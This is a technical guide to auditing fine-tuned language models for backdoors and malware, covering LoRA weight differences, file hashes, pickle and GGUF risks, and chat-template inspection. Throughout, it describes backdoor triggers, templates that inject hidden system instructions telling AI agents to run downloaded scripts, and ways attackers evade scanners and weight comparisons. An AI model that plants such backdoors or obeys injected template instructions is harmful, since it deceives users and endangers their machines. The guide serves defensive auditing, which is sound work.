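# How to audit a fine-tuned language model: weight differences, training data and provenance

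## What a fine-tuning run changes and what it leaves to inspect

A fine-tuned language model, or fine-tune, is one that somebody has trained further on additional data after its original general training. The model they started from is called the base model. Companies and hobbyists often make fine-tunes because the extra training costs a small fraction of what training from scratch would, and they share the results on public sites or sell them inside products. Auditing a fine-tune means finding out what the extra training did, what data probably went into it, and whether anybody along the way planted something harmful. The job often falls to a security engineer who did not train the suspect model (the fine-tune under audit) and has no specialist knowledge of fine-tuning.

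### Weights, layers and the residual stream

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a score for every token that might come next. Chat models are no exception: as Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains, they too continue a sequence of tokens. (Hugging Face is a company that runs a widely used public site for sharing models, and its software libraries set many of the file formats an auditor meets.)

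Most of a language model's computation is matrix multiplication. A weight matrix is a grid of numbers, called weights, that turns one vector, or list of numbers, into another. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, describes a language model as a long list of matrices and fine-tuning as changing the numbers in them. Subtracting a base model's matrix from the matching matrix of the suspect model gives the weight difference, ΔW. Nobody can make sense of these numbers one at a time, so an auditor needs to know what each matrix is for.

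Nearly all current language models arrange their matrices in a design called the transformer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes its parts. An embedding matrix turns each token into a vector, and a stack of blocks then processes these vectors. Each block has an attention layer, which moves information between token positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, which works on each position separately. An unembedding matrix turns the final vector into a score for each token in the vocabulary.

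The layers pass information to one another through the residual stream, a vector at each token position that starts as the token's embedding. Each layer reads the stream by multiplying it by a matrix, does a computation, and adds the result back in. The stream at any depth is therefore the sum of the embedding and everything the earlier layers have added. Information stays in the stream until a later layer cancels it.

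Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, write one block in two lines:

h′ = h + W_attn · a(h)

h″ = h′ + W_down · m(h′)

Here h is the stream as it enters the block, and a(h) and m(h′) are what the attention layer and the MLP compute before applying their last matrices, W_attn and W_down. The block writes into the stream only through these two matrices, so Petrowitsch and colleagues call them writers. The readers are the matrices that take the stream as input, namely the query, key and value matrices of the attention layer and the gate and up matrices of the MLP.

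Column j of a writer is the direction the block adds to the stream when hidden unit j, one of the layer's intermediate numbers, becomes active. A changed writer is therefore evidence about what the suspect model now tends to produce, and a changed reader is evidence about what it now responds to.

### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

In full fine-tuning, the trainer starts from the base weights and allows all of them to change. Each training example pairs a prompt x with a desired answer y. An optimiser adjusts the weights step by step to raise the sum of log P(y_t | x, y_<t), the log-probability of each answer token given the prompt and the answer so far. The output is a second complete model. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) estimates that storing 100 fine-tunes of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, would take about 35 TB.

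Their alternative, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, freezes the base matrix W₀ and trains only a small correction to it:

ΔW = (α/r) B A

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank r is far smaller than d or k. For an input x, the layer outputs W₀x + (α/r)BAx, where α is a constant the trainer picks to scale the correction. A starts with random numbers and B with zeros, so the correction is initially zero and training begins from the exact behaviour of the base model.

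A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has about 16.8 million weights, while a rank-16 correction to it has 131,072. Hu and colleagues cut the stored file for GPT-3 from 350 GB to 35 MB by using r = 4 and changing only the query and value matrices. The low rank also means the correction can change the layer's output in at most r independent directions, because BAx is a weighted sum of the r columns of B for any input x.

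Real adapters often depart from this formula. *LoRA*, a page in the documentation for Hugging Face's PEFT library, lists several variations. A trainer can scale by α/√r instead of α/r, give layers different ranks, train some modules in full and save them alongside A and B, or train the embeddings of selected tokens. LoRA-GA, an initialization method, alters the base weights before the first training step. To compute ΔW, an auditor has to take the scaling and ranks from the adapter's configuration and check the file for anything besides A and B.

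By default, the library adapts only the query and value matrices of each attention layer, both of which read from the residual stream. Comparing only the matrices that write to the stream would therefore show no change in such a fine-tune, even though nobody had hidden anything.

A trainer can release the LoRA adapter separately or merge it into the base model. Merging computes W₀ + (α/r)BA for each adapted matrix and saves the sum, which has the same shape as W₀ and runs just as fast. According to Hugging Face's *PEFT checkpoint format*, the result is an ordinary model, and its user can no longer detach the adapter or switch it off. The files no longer contain the rank, the scaling or the two factors. An auditor with the exact version of the base model can subtract its weights to recover ΔW, apart from rounding error, but not A and B, because many pairs of matrices have the same product.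 If the auditor subtracts the wrong base version, the result also includes every difference between that version and the right one.

### The files, and who gets them

| Artefact | What it holds | Does an outside auditor usually get it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The full model, or the adapter alone | Yes, for an open model |
| Adapter configuration | Rank, α, the list of adapted matrices, often the base model's name | Yes with a separate adapter; no after merging |
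| Tokenizer | The rules that cut text into tokens | Usually |
| Chat template | The script that formats each conversation before the model reads it | Usually, for a chat model |
| Training configuration | Learning rate, number of passes over the data, batch size | Sometimes |
| Logs | The loss and other measurements over the run | Rarely |
| Dataset manifest | A list of the data files, with versions and checksums | Rarely |
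| Intermediate checkpoints | Copies of the weights saved during the run | Rarely |

This pattern arises largely because the standard tools save some files by default, while a publisher has to upload others on purpose. For an adapter, the PEFT library saves the weights, a configuration file (adapter_config.json), and a README that serves as the model card, the public description of the model. In one Hugging Face example, the adapter weights for a 350-million-parameter model take up 6.3 MB. The configuration file has fields for the base model's name and revision. The revision can be empty, and the library can load the adapter without either field, so an auditor may receive a working adapter with no record of its base model.

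More evidence stays on the training machine. Hugging Face's *Trainer features* describes a training program that saves checkpoints at regular intervals and streams its logs to an outside tracking service. It can also store the state of the optimiser, the learning-rate schedule and the random-number generator, so that an interrupted run can resume. Publishers occasionally upload the whole checkpoint folder. One public checkpoint on Hugging Face includes 671 MB of optimiser state, a record of the trainer's progress and the saved training arguments. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) observe in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* that model-sharing sites rarely have the original training data.

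### A harmless example of a backdoor

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, which can be a word, phrase or topic. Khilar builds a harmless one, starting with a small model that answers questions about capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. For example, the model answers Lima when a user asks for the capital of Peru and says they think it is Quito. Khilar then puts the phrase "Quartz ledger:" before the question in a fraction of the training examples and changes the target answer in those examples to agree with the user. After training, the model answers Quito when the phrase comes before the question, but still answers Lima without it.

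A backdoor's attack success rate is the fraction of test prompts containing the trigger on which the hidden behaviour appears. It is near 1.00 for a working backdoor. Clean accuracy is the fraction of prompts without the trigger that the model answers correctly. It stays at about 0.88 in Khilar's models, so the owner has no reason to suspect a backdoor.

An auditor who doesn't know the trigger cannot measure the attack success rate, and cannot realistically guess the trigger. "Quartz ledger:" is four tokens long, and a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens allows roughly 6 × 10¹⁸ four-token phrases. A trigger can also be a topic instead of a fixed phrase. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained one model to bring up whales whenever the prompt is about classical music.

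### Four threats

A careless trainer may, without meaning harm, leave customer records in the data or damage abilities that the base model had. Hugging Face's documentation cites research in which LoRA training added directions to the weights that had little in common with the existing ones, and the model forgot some of what it had learned. Because nobody is hiding anything, ordinary tests and honest records can catch many of these problems.

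A malicious data supplier adds rows that pair a trigger with a bad answer, and an honest trainer unknowingly runs normal training code on them. The share of poisoned rows can be small. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues poisoned 1%, 3% and 5% of the training examples for their test adapters. The supplier controls only those rows, so cannot choose which matrices training changes or rearrange the weights afterwards.

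A malicious trainer can do both, and can also write a false account of the run. Petrowitsch and colleagues defeated methods that compare outputs or internal activity by adding a training penalty that kept the model close to its base on ordinary prompts. Training only the readers, or shuffling the hidden units (which leaves every answer the same), defeated methods that compare weights. Khilar also reviews proofs that someone who constructs the weights directly can, in certain kinds of network, hide a backdoor from any efficient test. Those proofs do not cover an attacker who can only poison the data.

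Someone can also swap or alter files after training has finished, which may take no machine-learning skill. For example, the chat template is a text file stored beside the tokenizer, and Hugging Face tells users that they can edit it directly. Editing it changes the model's input without changing any weights. AWS's *Handling Custom Chat Templates and Tokenizers* lists three files that can contain the template. After a swap, the trainer's data, logs and test results may all be genuine but describe a different model from the one that arrived.

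These four cases don't include a backdoor that was already in the base model. Subtracting the base weights also subtracts the backdoor, so auditors who compare the suspect model with its base have to trust that the base is clean.

### Four views on which evidence to trust

One view is that auditors should examine the files and weights first, because together they determine how the model responds. Auditors can compare them with the base model without having the training data or guessing the trigger, and often without running a program that may be hostile.

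Another view is that auditors should rely on the training data, since a poisoned behaviour usually enters through it and is written there in plain language. A reviewer can read a row that pairs "Quartz ledger:" with a wrong answer, but cannot read a weight matrix that way.

Some auditors would instead begin with provenance, the record of where the model, its data and its files came from and who handled them. If the trainer signed the files, checking the signatures can reveal a replaced file that no test of the model's answers would catch.

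The remaining approach is to observe the model's behaviour, because users see only its answers. Auditors can run the suspect model and its base on the same prompts to see whether they respond differently. Running the model is also the only way to confirm that a candidate trigger works.

The views differ on false alarms, deliberate hiding, and which evidence can settle whether a given threat is present. Khilar took two clean, unrelated fine-tunes of the same base model, ranked every token by how strongly the weight difference acted on it, and found that the two rankings correlated at +0.78. A large change in the weights is therefore weak evidence of a backdoor until the auditor knows how often harmless fine-tunes look the same. A similar doubt applies to odd rows in a dataset and odd answers in a test. On deliberate hiding, Petrowitsch and colleagues found no single method that withstood both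 the training penalty and the changes aimed at weight comparisons. It is also unclear at the outset how much a signed record proves if the attacker signed it, whether any number of clean answers can rule out a backdoor whose trigger is unknown, and how much an auditor can conclude without the training data.

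## Comparing the files: code, chat template, tokenizer and stray data

Most malicious models that researchers have found on public sites carried ordinary malware or an altered chat template. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026) describes a repository that copied the model card of a genuine OpenAI release and added a Python script that downloaded password-stealing software. In November of the same year, Düzgün's *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (2026) reported five malicious models on Hugging Face. All five had altered templates, and two also had a Windows program attached to the end of the model file.

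Neither kind of attack requires any training. An auditor can find both by comparing the suspect model's files with the base model's, without running the model, so the comparison is a sensible place to start. We can't infer from these cases how common learned backdoors are, because the researchers who found them were looking for malware and bad templates.

### The file list and hashes

The auditor first downloads the suspect model without loading it, records the commit (the identifier of that version of the repository), and computes a SHA-256 hash of every file. A SHA-256 hash is a 256-bit fingerprint that changes if any byte in the file changes. The auditor then hashes the base model's files and compares the two sets of hashes to find which files are identical and which need a closer look.

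After ordinary full fine-tuning, the weights and model card differ from the base model's, and config.json, which holds the model's dimensions and settings, usually does too. The tokenizer files may have new hashes only because a different library version saved them in a different layout, so the auditor should compare the files' contents before treating a new hash as suspicious.

Any program or script in the repository needs an explanation. Some model designs are too new for the standard libraries and come with their own Python files, but the base model should then have the same files. The repository that HiddenLayer found contained start.bat and loader.py, which a set of weights doesn't need. The Hacker News (2026) lists six more repositories with a similar loader. It also reports that the repository HiddenLayer found reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list with about 244,000 downloads,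 a figure the attackers had probably inflated.

Publishers can replace a file after a review. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) therefore recommends recording the commit and hash of the reviewed file and giving colleagues that exact copy. A matching hash only proves that the file hasn't changed, so a file that was already harmful when its hash was recorded will still match.

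### Formats that can run code on loading

Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the objects, and these instructions can call functions, so loading the file can run an attacker's code. PyTorch, the library most fine-tuning tools are built on, traditionally saves weights in pickle files ending in .bin, .pt or .pth. Since version 2.6, PyTorch has blocked most of these calls by default, but older installations and scripts that turn off the protection are still exposed.

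Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025) reports two pickle models that opened a reverse shell, which lets a remote attacker control the machine. The security company Rapid7 found .pth files that installed remote-access software. Adapters carry the same risk. *Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, 2026) describes two LoRA weight files that ran shell commands, read sensitive files and connected to outside servers when opened in a controlled environment.

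Safetensors is a safer format for weights because the file contains no instructions to run. It has a header listing each tensor (a named array of numbers, such as one weight matrix) with its number type, shape and position, followed by the numbers themselves. If the base model uses safetensors but the suspect model comes only as pickle, the auditor should ask why.

GGUF, the usual format for running models on a personal computer, puts the weights, tokenizer, settings and chat template in one file. It doesn't use pickle either, but the software that reads it can have bugs. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) discusses a 2024 flaw in llama-cpp-python, a program for running GGUF models, that let a chat template execute code on the host machine. *Bleeding Llama*, an analysis written by an AI agent and published by Suiche (2026), covers a more recent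 flaw in Ollama, another such program. A crafted GGUF file could make Ollama leak the contents of its memory.

Some repositories include custom Python code for loading the model. Hugging Face's Transformers library is supposed to run this code only if the user sets trust_remote_code to true. SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code* (2026) reports that on 4 June 2026 the company Pluto Security disclosed a way around this setting. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026), a field in config.json called _attn_implementation_internal could name an attacker's repository, and the library would download and run Python code from there during a routine load. Storing the weights as safetensors gave no protection, because the attack didn't involve the weights.

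INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists every version of Transformers before 5.3.0 as vulnerable, while Tarre (2026), in *Hugging Face Transformers flaw enabled remote code*, gives a narrower range, from 4.56.0 through 5.2.x. Either way, an auditor should use 5.3.0 or later. OSV's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026) describes a second flaw from the same month, in which the code for loading LightGlue, an image-matching model, overrode the same setting. Two such flaws in a month are a good reason to load an unfamiliar model only on an isolated machine that holds no passwords or access keys. A config.json often records the name of the base model, but any other repository name in it needs explaining.

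### Tensors, tokenizer and generation settings

The auditor can read the names, shapes and data types of all the tensors from the header of a safetensors or GGUF file. The tokenizer and generation settings are in small text files next to the weights, or in the metadata of a GGUF file.

| Item | What an ordinary fine-tune changes | What needs explaining |
|---|---|---|
| Tensor names | Nothing, in a full or merged model; a separate adapter has pairs of A and B matrices | Extra layers or modules, or missing ones |
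| Tensor shapes | Extra rows in the embedding and unembedding matrices, for added tokens | Any other difference |
| Number types | 32-bit numbers become 16-bit, or fewer bits after quantisation | A mixture that the stated quantisation method does not produce |
| Tokenizer vocabulary | A few added tokens for padding, speaker roles or tool calls | An existing token with a new number; an added token that spells an everyday word, name or phrase |
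| Tokenizer text rules | Usually nothing | Rules that delete or replace particular strings |
| Special tokens | The padding token or the end-of-turn marker | Role markers that differ from the base model's; an ordinary word as the end marker |
| Generation settings | Temperature (how random the choice of token is), length limits, end marker | Lists that force, ban or favour particular tokens |

Quantisation rounds the weights to fewer bits so that the model uses less memory. Converting a model to GGUF also renames its tensors. The auditor should compare a suspect GGUF model with a GGUF version of the base model to avoid a long list of meaningless differences.

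The auditor should check the tokenizer because the weights operate only on token numbers. If someone swaps the numbers of two words in the tokenizer file, the model processes each word as the other, even though the weights are unchanged. Running both tokenizers over a large sample of text and comparing the numbers will catch changes to common words. The sample may not include a rare string affected by a changed rule, so the auditor should also compare the tokenizer files directly.

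The number of added tokens should roughly match the number of new embedding rows. A few spare rows are normal, because trainers often round the vocabulary size up to a convenient multiple for speed.

Special tokens mark where each speaker's turn begins and ends. Even accidental mistakes in these tokens can do harm. Fogel and colleagues cite earlier work in which using a different format from the one a model was trained on led it to comply with requests it would otherwise have refused.

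### The chat template, line by line

The chat template, usually written in a language called Jinja2, runs before every answer and can add text that never appears in the chat window.

Fogel and colleagues tested templates that behaved like the originals unless the latest user message contained a trigger phrase. When it did, the template placed an extra system instruction before the operator's instructions. Across eighteen models, the trigger phrase reduced average factual accuracy from 90% to 15%, and a version meant to insert an attacker's web address succeeded more than 80% of the time. Answers to other prompts were no worse than before. The added code was fewer than ten lines, in templates that can run to hundreds.

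The auditor should extract the template from the downloaded file, because an attacker can make the repository's web page display a clean template while the file contains a different one (Pillar Security, 2025). In a safetensors model the template may be in more than one file, so the auditor also has to find out which copy the software will use.

The next step is to compare the template with the base model's line by line. Trainers have plenty of honest reasons to edit one, such as adding a company's system prompt or changing how the model calls tools. Fogel and colleagues point out that treating every difference as suspicious would cause too many false alarms, and suggest looking for a combination of three things:

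- a loop over the messages in the conversation
- a condition that checks the user's words for a particular string
- a system instruction that the template adds when the condition is true

The condition is the most informative of these. Legitimate conditions mostly check who wrote a message or whether tools are available. Some look for a formatting marker in the text, but a condition that checks for everyday words needs an explanation. Encoded strings, invisible characters and text that the template assembles from fragments also need an explanation, since an attacker can use them to evade a pattern search.

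Fogel and colleagues counted only 3,130 distinct templates in over 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face. Most publishers evidently reuse a standard template, so one that appears nowhere else is worth reading closely. An auditor who can't explain a difference can, in many programs, load the base model's template instead of the one supplied. This removes whatever was in the suspect template, though the model may perform worse if its trainer used a different format.

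### File size against the header

The header of a GGUF file gives the position and size of every tensor, and therefore where the file ought to end:

expected end = start of the data section + the largest value of (tensor offset + tensor size)

Subtracting this from the actual file size gives the number of stray bytes. An ordinary file has none, or a few dozen bytes of padding. Programs such as llama.cpp and LM Studio read only the ranges listed in the header, so a model with several megabytes of extra data loads and answers normally. The safetensors loader prevents this by rejecting any file that the listed tensors do not fill exactly.

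A file can also be too small to hold the model it supposedly contains. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* describes a 10.2 KB file whose config.json had the dimensions of a small Qwen2 model, and puts the expected size at about 300 MB. That estimate looks low, because a Qwen2 model with those dimensions has roughly half a billion weights, which would take up almost 1 GB at 16 bits each.

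The size check cannot find data hidden inside the weights. *EvilModel*, a 2021 study mentioned by Düzgün, hid malware in the low bits of the weights, where small changes barely affect the answers. Comparing those bits with the base model's would not help much, because fine-tuning also alters them. Data hidden this way does nothing until another program extracts and runs it, and an auditor has a better chance of finding that program than the data.

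### The Malspark scan of November 2026

Düzgün, who writes for the site Malspark, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026. ThreatRoundup's summary of the findings, *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), adds that the scan covered 572,184 chat templates. Düzgün reported five malicious models from two accounts, with 2,428 downloads in total by the next day.

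The account Mir2k had published two models that it advertised as uncensored, which accounted for 1,946 of the downloads. Both files had a Windows program called ollie after the last tensor. Ollie steals browser passwords, records keystrokes and mines cryptocurrency. The owner uploaded the files with clean templates on 22 and 24 November, then replaced the templates on 26 November. The new templates contained an instruction for the model to begin every answer with a command. Running that command would extract ollie from the model file and start it, but just loading the model would not.

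People who downloaded the files before 26 November therefore have the program without the template that activates it. 黃's news article *免費本地AI藏致命木馬* wrongly describes the early uploads as completely clean, and a reader who believed that might keep an infected file.

The account timdedid had published three identical models. If the user's message contained "What is", their chat template added a fake system instruction to download a script and run it in a hidden window. The instruction was aimed at AI agents, which are models with permission to use tools. Düzgün could not recover the script, so its purpose is unknown.

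Düzgün has something to gain from these findings, because the same post promotes a scanning tool, gguf-radar. Düzgün also describes 2,428 downloads as "2400+ victims" in the headline, while acknowledging in the text that Hugging Face counts downloads and not people.

KIberblick, a German site, independently checked part of Düzgün's account. On 29 November it found a timdedid model still available from Ollama's library, with a SHA-256 hash matching the one Düzgün had published for a malicious file. By then, Hugging Face's interface listed all five repositories as disabled. KIberblick did not download the model, test gguf-radar or examine the Mir2k files, so the description of ollie still rests on Düzgün's analysis.

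Five models in 3.27 million is about one in 650,000. This is a minimum because it counts only models that were still online and that Düzgün's method could recognise. *Canary*, an unsigned audit of about 185,000 GGUF models, lists 24 dangerous templates, or about one in 7,700. Twenty are written to run code through a vulnerable loader, and four change the model's answers without running any code. At least one is in a repository with "test" in its name, so some may be researchers' experiments. No outsider has confirmed the audit's claim of zero false positives. Neither figure is a reliable estimate of how common such models are.

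### What file scanners catch and miss

According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, the site scans every file at each commit. A file without a badge may be waiting for its scan, or the scan may have failed, so a missing warning does not mean the file passed.

Scanners do catch some malicious pickle files. Hugging Face had already flagged the LoRA files that Ali examined, although anyone could still download them. The Next Web (2026) reports that the security company Protect AI had examined more than four million models and found about 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 of them, or around 1.3% of the models. Many of these issues may be harmless, since Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* notes that code inside model weights is not always malicious. An auditor therefore still has to find out what the flagged code does.

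The two reverse-shell models from 2025 show how a pickle scanner can fail. Hugging Face used Picklescan, which compares the functions in a file with a list of dangerous ones. ReversingLabs, the company that found the models, notes that other researchers had already discovered harmful functions missing from the list. The attackers had also packed the models in an unusual archive format and deliberately broken the pickle data. Python runs pickle instructions one at a time, so the malicious code would run before Python reached the broken part, while Picklescan reported an error and missed the code. The models apparently stayed online for more than eight months. Hugging Face has since improved how Picklescan handles broken files, but when someone found the fake Qwen2 model, every scanner showed either "No issue" or "Queued" for it.

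Altered templates are harder for these tools to catch, because they contain neither pickle code nor a known virus. Fogel and colleagues uploaded several poisoned GGUF models to Hugging Face, and the completed scan of a backdoored Phi-4 model raised no flags. They told Hugging Face and LM Studio, but neither had committed to a fix when the paper came out. Pillar Security had reported the problem to both companies in June 2025 and concluded that the companies considered vetting models the user's job.

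Scanners can also miss stray data. ThreatRoundup reports that antivirus and pickle scanners raised no alert on the live Mir2k files. One of the two files held ollie in compressed form, which removes the byte patterns that antivirus programs look for. The files may also have been too large to scan. KIberblick, citing Hugging Face's documentation, reports that the site scans only files under 2 GB, and a user describes the same limit in *ClamAV*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum about the antivirus engine of that name. But Cisco has announced that it will scan every public file on the site with an updated version of the engine. If the limit still applies, it excludes most models of useful size. One of the Mir2k models has nine billion weights, which take up about 4.5 GB even at four bits each.

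Tools such as gguf-radar and the one described in *Canary* check for suspicious templates, and gguf-radar also checks for stray bytes. Both are new, and KIberblick advises reading gguf-radar's code before using it, and running the tool in isolation.

Even a perfect file scanner would pass a model with a learned backdoor. Khilar's "Quartz ledger:" model, which gives a wrong capital city when a prompt begins with that phrase, needs no extra code, altered template or stray data. Its backdoor consists entirely of changes to the numbers in the weight matrices, and every fine-tune changes those numbers.

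## Measuring the weight difference: how much changed, and where

An auditor who finds nothing wrong in the files can move on to the weight difference. The first step is to find which matrices changed, how large each change is, how the changes are distributed over the layers, and how many directions each one acts in. None of this requires running the suspect model, and it can be quick. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, computed a size statistic over all 196 matrix updates in an adapter in under a second on an ordinary processor.

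These measurements can show that a model does not match its trainer's description. To find a backdoor with them, an auditor also needs other fine-tunes of the same base model for comparison.

### Subtracting the right base model

A model's name does not identify its weights exactly. Publishers update their repositories, and many models come in a plain version and an instruction-tuned version with the same tensor names and shapes. Subtracting the wrong version's weights produces no error message. The auditor should download the revision given in the adapter's configuration or the model card, or try each plausible revision if neither gives one.

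Exact matches between tensors help to identify the right revision of the base model. Many fine-tunes leave some tensors unchanged, such as the embeddings, and two tensors with millions of entries are identical only if they have a common origin. Two revisions can share the same embeddings, though, so matching embeddings don't establish which revision was used. The best candidate is the revision with the most exact matches and the smallest differences elsewhere.

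The auditor then pairs the tensors by name, converts both to 32-bit numbers and subtracts. Both models must use the same layout. GPT-2, for example, stores its matrices transposed, with rows and columns swapped, and combines the query, key and value matrices into one. If someone has converted only one of the two models to another layout, subtracting two square matrices will still run without an error but give a meaningless result. If the trainer added tokens, the auditor should compare only the embedding rows that both models have.

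Some trainers also load the base model in 4-bit form to save memory. If they merge the adapter into those rounded weights, subtracting the original base weights gives the adapter's change plus the rounding error. A separate adapter avoids most of these problems, because ΔW can be computed directly as (α/r)BA.

### The size of the change

The usual measure of a matrix's size is its Frobenius norm. To compute it, square every entry, add the squares and take the square root:

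‖ΔW‖_F = √(sum of all ΔW_ij²)

Large matrices tend to have large norms simply because they have more entries. Dividing by the norm of the matching base matrix makes the sizes easier to compare:

relative change = ‖ΔW‖_F / ‖W₀‖_F

Fine-tuning can change a model's weights very little relative to the base weights. In Khilar's experiments, a clean fine-tune changed the measured matrices by 0.06 to 0.11% of the base norm.

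Changes this small can disappear when the trainer saves the model. Many publishers use bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which neighbouring values are about 0.4 to 0.8% apart. If training moves a weight by less than half that gap, rounding restores the old value. (Khilar trained in 32-bit numbers, which avoids the problem.) Many entries of ΔW can therefore be zero even in a matrix that was fine-tuned, so the auditor should call a matrix untouched only if every entry is zero.

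Quantising a model to four bits per weight can introduce a rounding error of several per cent of the weights' norm, or dozens of times the change Khilar measured. Comparing two quantised models then mostly measures rounding, so the auditor should ask for the unquantised weights.

To see where the change is, the auditor can compute a layer profile. Rane (2026), in *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes*, defines it as each layer's share of the total:

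p(ℓ) = (sum of ‖ΔW‖_F over the matrices in layer ℓ) / (the same sum over all layers)

If a model has 28 layers and the change is spread evenly across them, each layer's share is about 3.6%. Layers that the trainer froze have a share of zero. Two runs whose weight changes differ only in overall size have the same profile of shares across layers.

### The directions of the change

Two changes with the same norm can have very different effects on a model. Singular value decomposition, or SVD, shows the difference by writing a matrix as a sum of simple parts:

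ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part maps one input direction, v, to one output direction, u, with strength given by the singular value σ. The input directions are perpendicular to one another, and so are the output directions. The Frobenius norm is √(σ₁² + σ₂² + …).

Take a tiny adapter of rank 1, where B is the column (3, 4), A is the row (1, 0) and the scale α/r is 2:

ΔW = 2BA = [[6, 0], [8, 0]]

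Its norm is √(36 + 64) = 10, and its only non-zero singular value is also 10. The input (1, 0) produces (6, 8), a vector of length 10, while the input (0, 1) produces the zero vector, so the whole change acts on one input direction.

The matrix [[7.07, 0], [0, 7.07]] also has a norm of 10, but both of its singular values are 7.07, so every input of length 1 produces an output of length 7.07. An auditor who recorded only the norms could not tell the two changes apart.

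A backdoor might resemble the one-direction change, because it links one trigger to one response, whereas ordinary training adjusts many things at once. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues based a detector on this idea. But a harmless fine-tune for a narrow task could also change the weights mainly in a few directions. Singular values give only the strength of each direction, so an auditor must decode a direction into words to find out what it is about.

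### A shortcut for adapters

Building ΔW for a large matrix is wasteful when the adapter's rank is 16, because at most 16 singular values can be non-zero. Rane and Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues both avoid it with a QR factorisation. This splits a tall matrix into Q, whose columns are perpendicular and have length 1, and a small square matrix R:

B = Q_B R_B

Aᵀ = Q_A R_A

ΔW = Q_B [(α/r) R_B R_Aᵀ] Q_Aᵀ

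The two Q matrices affect the directions of the change but not its strengths, so the matrix in square brackets has the same non-zero singular values as ΔW. At rank 16, that matrix has only 256 entries, however large the original layer is.

In the small example, B has length 5, so Q_B is (0.6, 0.8) and R_B is 5. A has length 1, so R_A is 1. The bracket is 2 × 5 × 1 = 10, the singular value found above.

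Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues write the bracket without the factor α/r. Omitting it changes the size of the singular values but not their ratios, so an auditor comparing adapters with different scales needs to include it.

A full fine-tune or a merged model has no separate B and A matrices to factorise, so the auditor has to decompose ΔW itself. An approximate method that finds only the largest singular values can save time.

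### Checking the trainer's description

If the model card describes a rank-16 LoRA adapter on the query and value matrices, merged into the base model, ΔW should be zero for every other matrix. For each query and value matrix, ΔW should have up to 16 clear singular values, followed by many much smaller ones from rounding. If rounding has erased much of the change, the drop after the sixteenth may be hard to see.

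| Trainer's claim | What ΔW should look like | What needs explaining |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA of rank r | At most r singular values above the rounding noise in each adapted matrix | More than r clear singular values |
| Named target modules | Exactly zero in all other matrices | A change in any other matrix |
| Full fine-tuning | Some change in nearly every matrix | Whole layers at exactly zero |
| Frozen layers | Exactly zero in those layers | Any change there |
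| Frozen embeddings | Exactly zero, apart from rows for added tokens | A few changed rows |
| No quantisation at any stage | No noise in untouched matrices | Small differences of similar relative size in every matrix |

Most mismatches have innocent explanations. A trainer who merges two rank-16 adapters one after the other can produce 32 clear singular values, and people copy model cards without updating them. The auditor should ask the trainer about the mismatch before drawing a conclusion.

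A weight difference that matches the description of the training run doesn't rule out a backdoor either. Khilar froze the first six layers and still installed a backdoor that worked on every triggered prompt. The weight difference in the frozen layers was exactly zero, which is consistent with an honest description of the run. Khilar could also add random noise of an ordinary size to frozen layers without weakening the backdoor, so an attacker can hide that those layers were frozen.

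Embeddings need a separate, row-by-row check, because a few changed rows can be enough for a backdoor but barely affect the norm of a table with tens of thousands of rows. Khilar cites TrojFM, an attack that changes only the embedding rows of the trigger's tokens and succeeded in 93.5 to 98.3% of attempts.

The E-PUR method looks for such changes in BERT, an older language model. It divides the size of the change in each word's embedding row by the logarithm of the word's frequency. In one test, trigger words scored about 0.44, while ordinary words scored below 0.1. E-PUR would find nothing in Khilar's models, because Khilar froze their embeddings.

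### Why size alone is weak evidence

Poisoning adds little to the weight change that ordinary training makes. Lelle trained rank-16 adapters for Qwen 2.5 1.5B to recognise prompt injections (text that tries to hijack a model's instructions). Lelle added up to 50 poisoned examples to a clean training set of 546. In each one, a prompt injection followed the trigger phrase "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" and was labelled "benign". With 25 of these examples, the adapter labelled every test injection benign when the trigger was present.

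On average, the changes in the poisoned adapters were only 0.4 to 2.9% larger than in the clean ones, depending on the type of matrix. Ordinary differences between training runs can be much larger. Khilar found that the norms of clean fine-tunes ranged from 0.96 to 1.05 times the median for SmolLM2, and from 0.60 to 1.27 times the median for Qwen2.5-0.5B, with each fine-tune compared to the median clean fine-tune of the same base. At a quarter of the usual learning rate, the change was smaller in every matrix that Khilar measured.

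LoRA rank has a similar effect. Rane trained a classifier only on rank-16 adapters to predict the subject of an adapter's training data from its norms, layer profile and singular values. When Rane tested it on five rank-64 adapters, it labelled all of them medical, although only one was. An auditor should compare an adapter only with others of the same rank.

Lelle did find a size statistic that separated clean from poisoned adapters on the 1.5-billion-parameter model. It is the standard deviation of the norms across the 196 matrices, after a correction for matrix size, so it measures how unevenly the change is spread. Its AUC (the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned adapter scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one) was 1.00, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

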